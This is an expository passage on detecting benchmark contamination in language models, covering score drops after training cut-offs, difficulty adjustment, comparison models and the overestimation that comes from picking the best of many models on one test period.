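If a model has memorised older test items, it should score lower on items released after its training data ended. Developers can look for this drop by plotting scores against release dates. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did so for six models on a benchmark of 322 programming problems and found no sharp drop.

However, each point on their graph is the average score on all problems released in a given year or later, which smooths out sudden changes. The table shows a hypothetical model that solves 60% of problems released before 2024 and 30% of later ones, with the same number of problems each year.

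| Release year | Score on that year's problems | Average for that year and later |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60% | 50% |
| 2021 | 60% | 48% |
| 2022 | 60% | 45% |
| 2023 | 60% | 40% |
| 2024 | 30% | 30% |
| 2025 | 30% | 30% |

The score halves in 2024, but the averages decline over several years. Plotting each year separately is better, although small samples make the results noisy. With 40 problems a year and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

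Even a year-by-year plot can miss leakage if new items have old near-duplicates. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions within days of each contest, but found that similar versions of eight of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition, were already online. These were mostly easier problems and had little effect on the overall results. But old copies and clusters that recur after the cut-off can raise scores on both sides of it, so leakage need not produce a drop in scores.

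Changes in difficulty can also hide a drop in scores or create a false one. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), all the models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, as expected if there was leakage. On two other competitions, the differences were mixed or reversed, which suggests that difficulty had changed.

Balunovic and colleagues used human results to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. If the same share of contestants reached 10 points one year and 8 the next, the second contest was probably harder. With this adjustment, many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would predict, and one scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller for a less well-known competition, whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

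Without human results, a model with an earlier cut-off can serve as the comparison. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which studies how language models rate company earnings calls, warns that changes after a cut-off may reflect a trend common to all models. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 70% on items from before its cut-off to 50% on items from after it, while a model whose cut-off precedes all the items falls from 60% to 48%. The second model had seen neither group, so its 12-point fall is probably due to difficulty. The other 8 points of the first model's fall could come from leakage, provided the change in difficulty affects both models equally.

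A model may also do worse on later text because the language is unfamiliar, even if it has seen neither the earlier nor the later text. Rosenblat and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each passage with paraphrases that used the same names and ideas. They also tested GPT-4o mini, which has the same cut-off as GPT-4o. If changes in language explained GPT-4o's AUC of 0.79, the smaller model should have scored similarly, but its AUC was only 0.56. This comparison is not decisive, because a smaller model may memorise less.

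### Choosing models on the same test period

A developer who tests many models on one period and picks the best will usually overestimate that model's performance. This can happen even if every date is correct, because the developer's choices depend on the test results.

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 200 independent examples. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average. If clustering reduces the information in the 200 examples to that of 48 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the best score will average about 89%. Versions of the same model usually share many errors, so their best score will exceed 80% by less.

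Forecasting tests are especially vulnerable because one event can decide many questions. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins that either all land heads two thirds of the time or all land tails two thirds of the time, with each case equally likely. If the coins favour heads, a forecaster who always gives heads a two-thirds chance will usually beat one who always says 50%. Averaged over both cases, though, the first forecaster has a worse logarithmic score, −0.75 compared with −0.69 (higher is better). Similarly, the top model in a single test period may have happened to predict the right election result.

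The remedy is to test the chosen model once on a fresh, later period. For forecasters, both the forecast date and the outcome dates must be later, so that the same undecided election doesn't appear in both tests. Jarmak recommends recording every use of the final test set and letting developers see only the results agreed in advance. Once developers have used failures on the test set to improve a model, that set becomes validation data.

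A new test period may contain few examples, especially if it must begin after the model's release. Jarmak advises accepting a wider margin of error or comparing fewer models rather than reusing the old test period. Paleka and colleagues add that the questions in a short test period resolve quickly, and a model that scores well on them may not do as well on longer-term forecasts.
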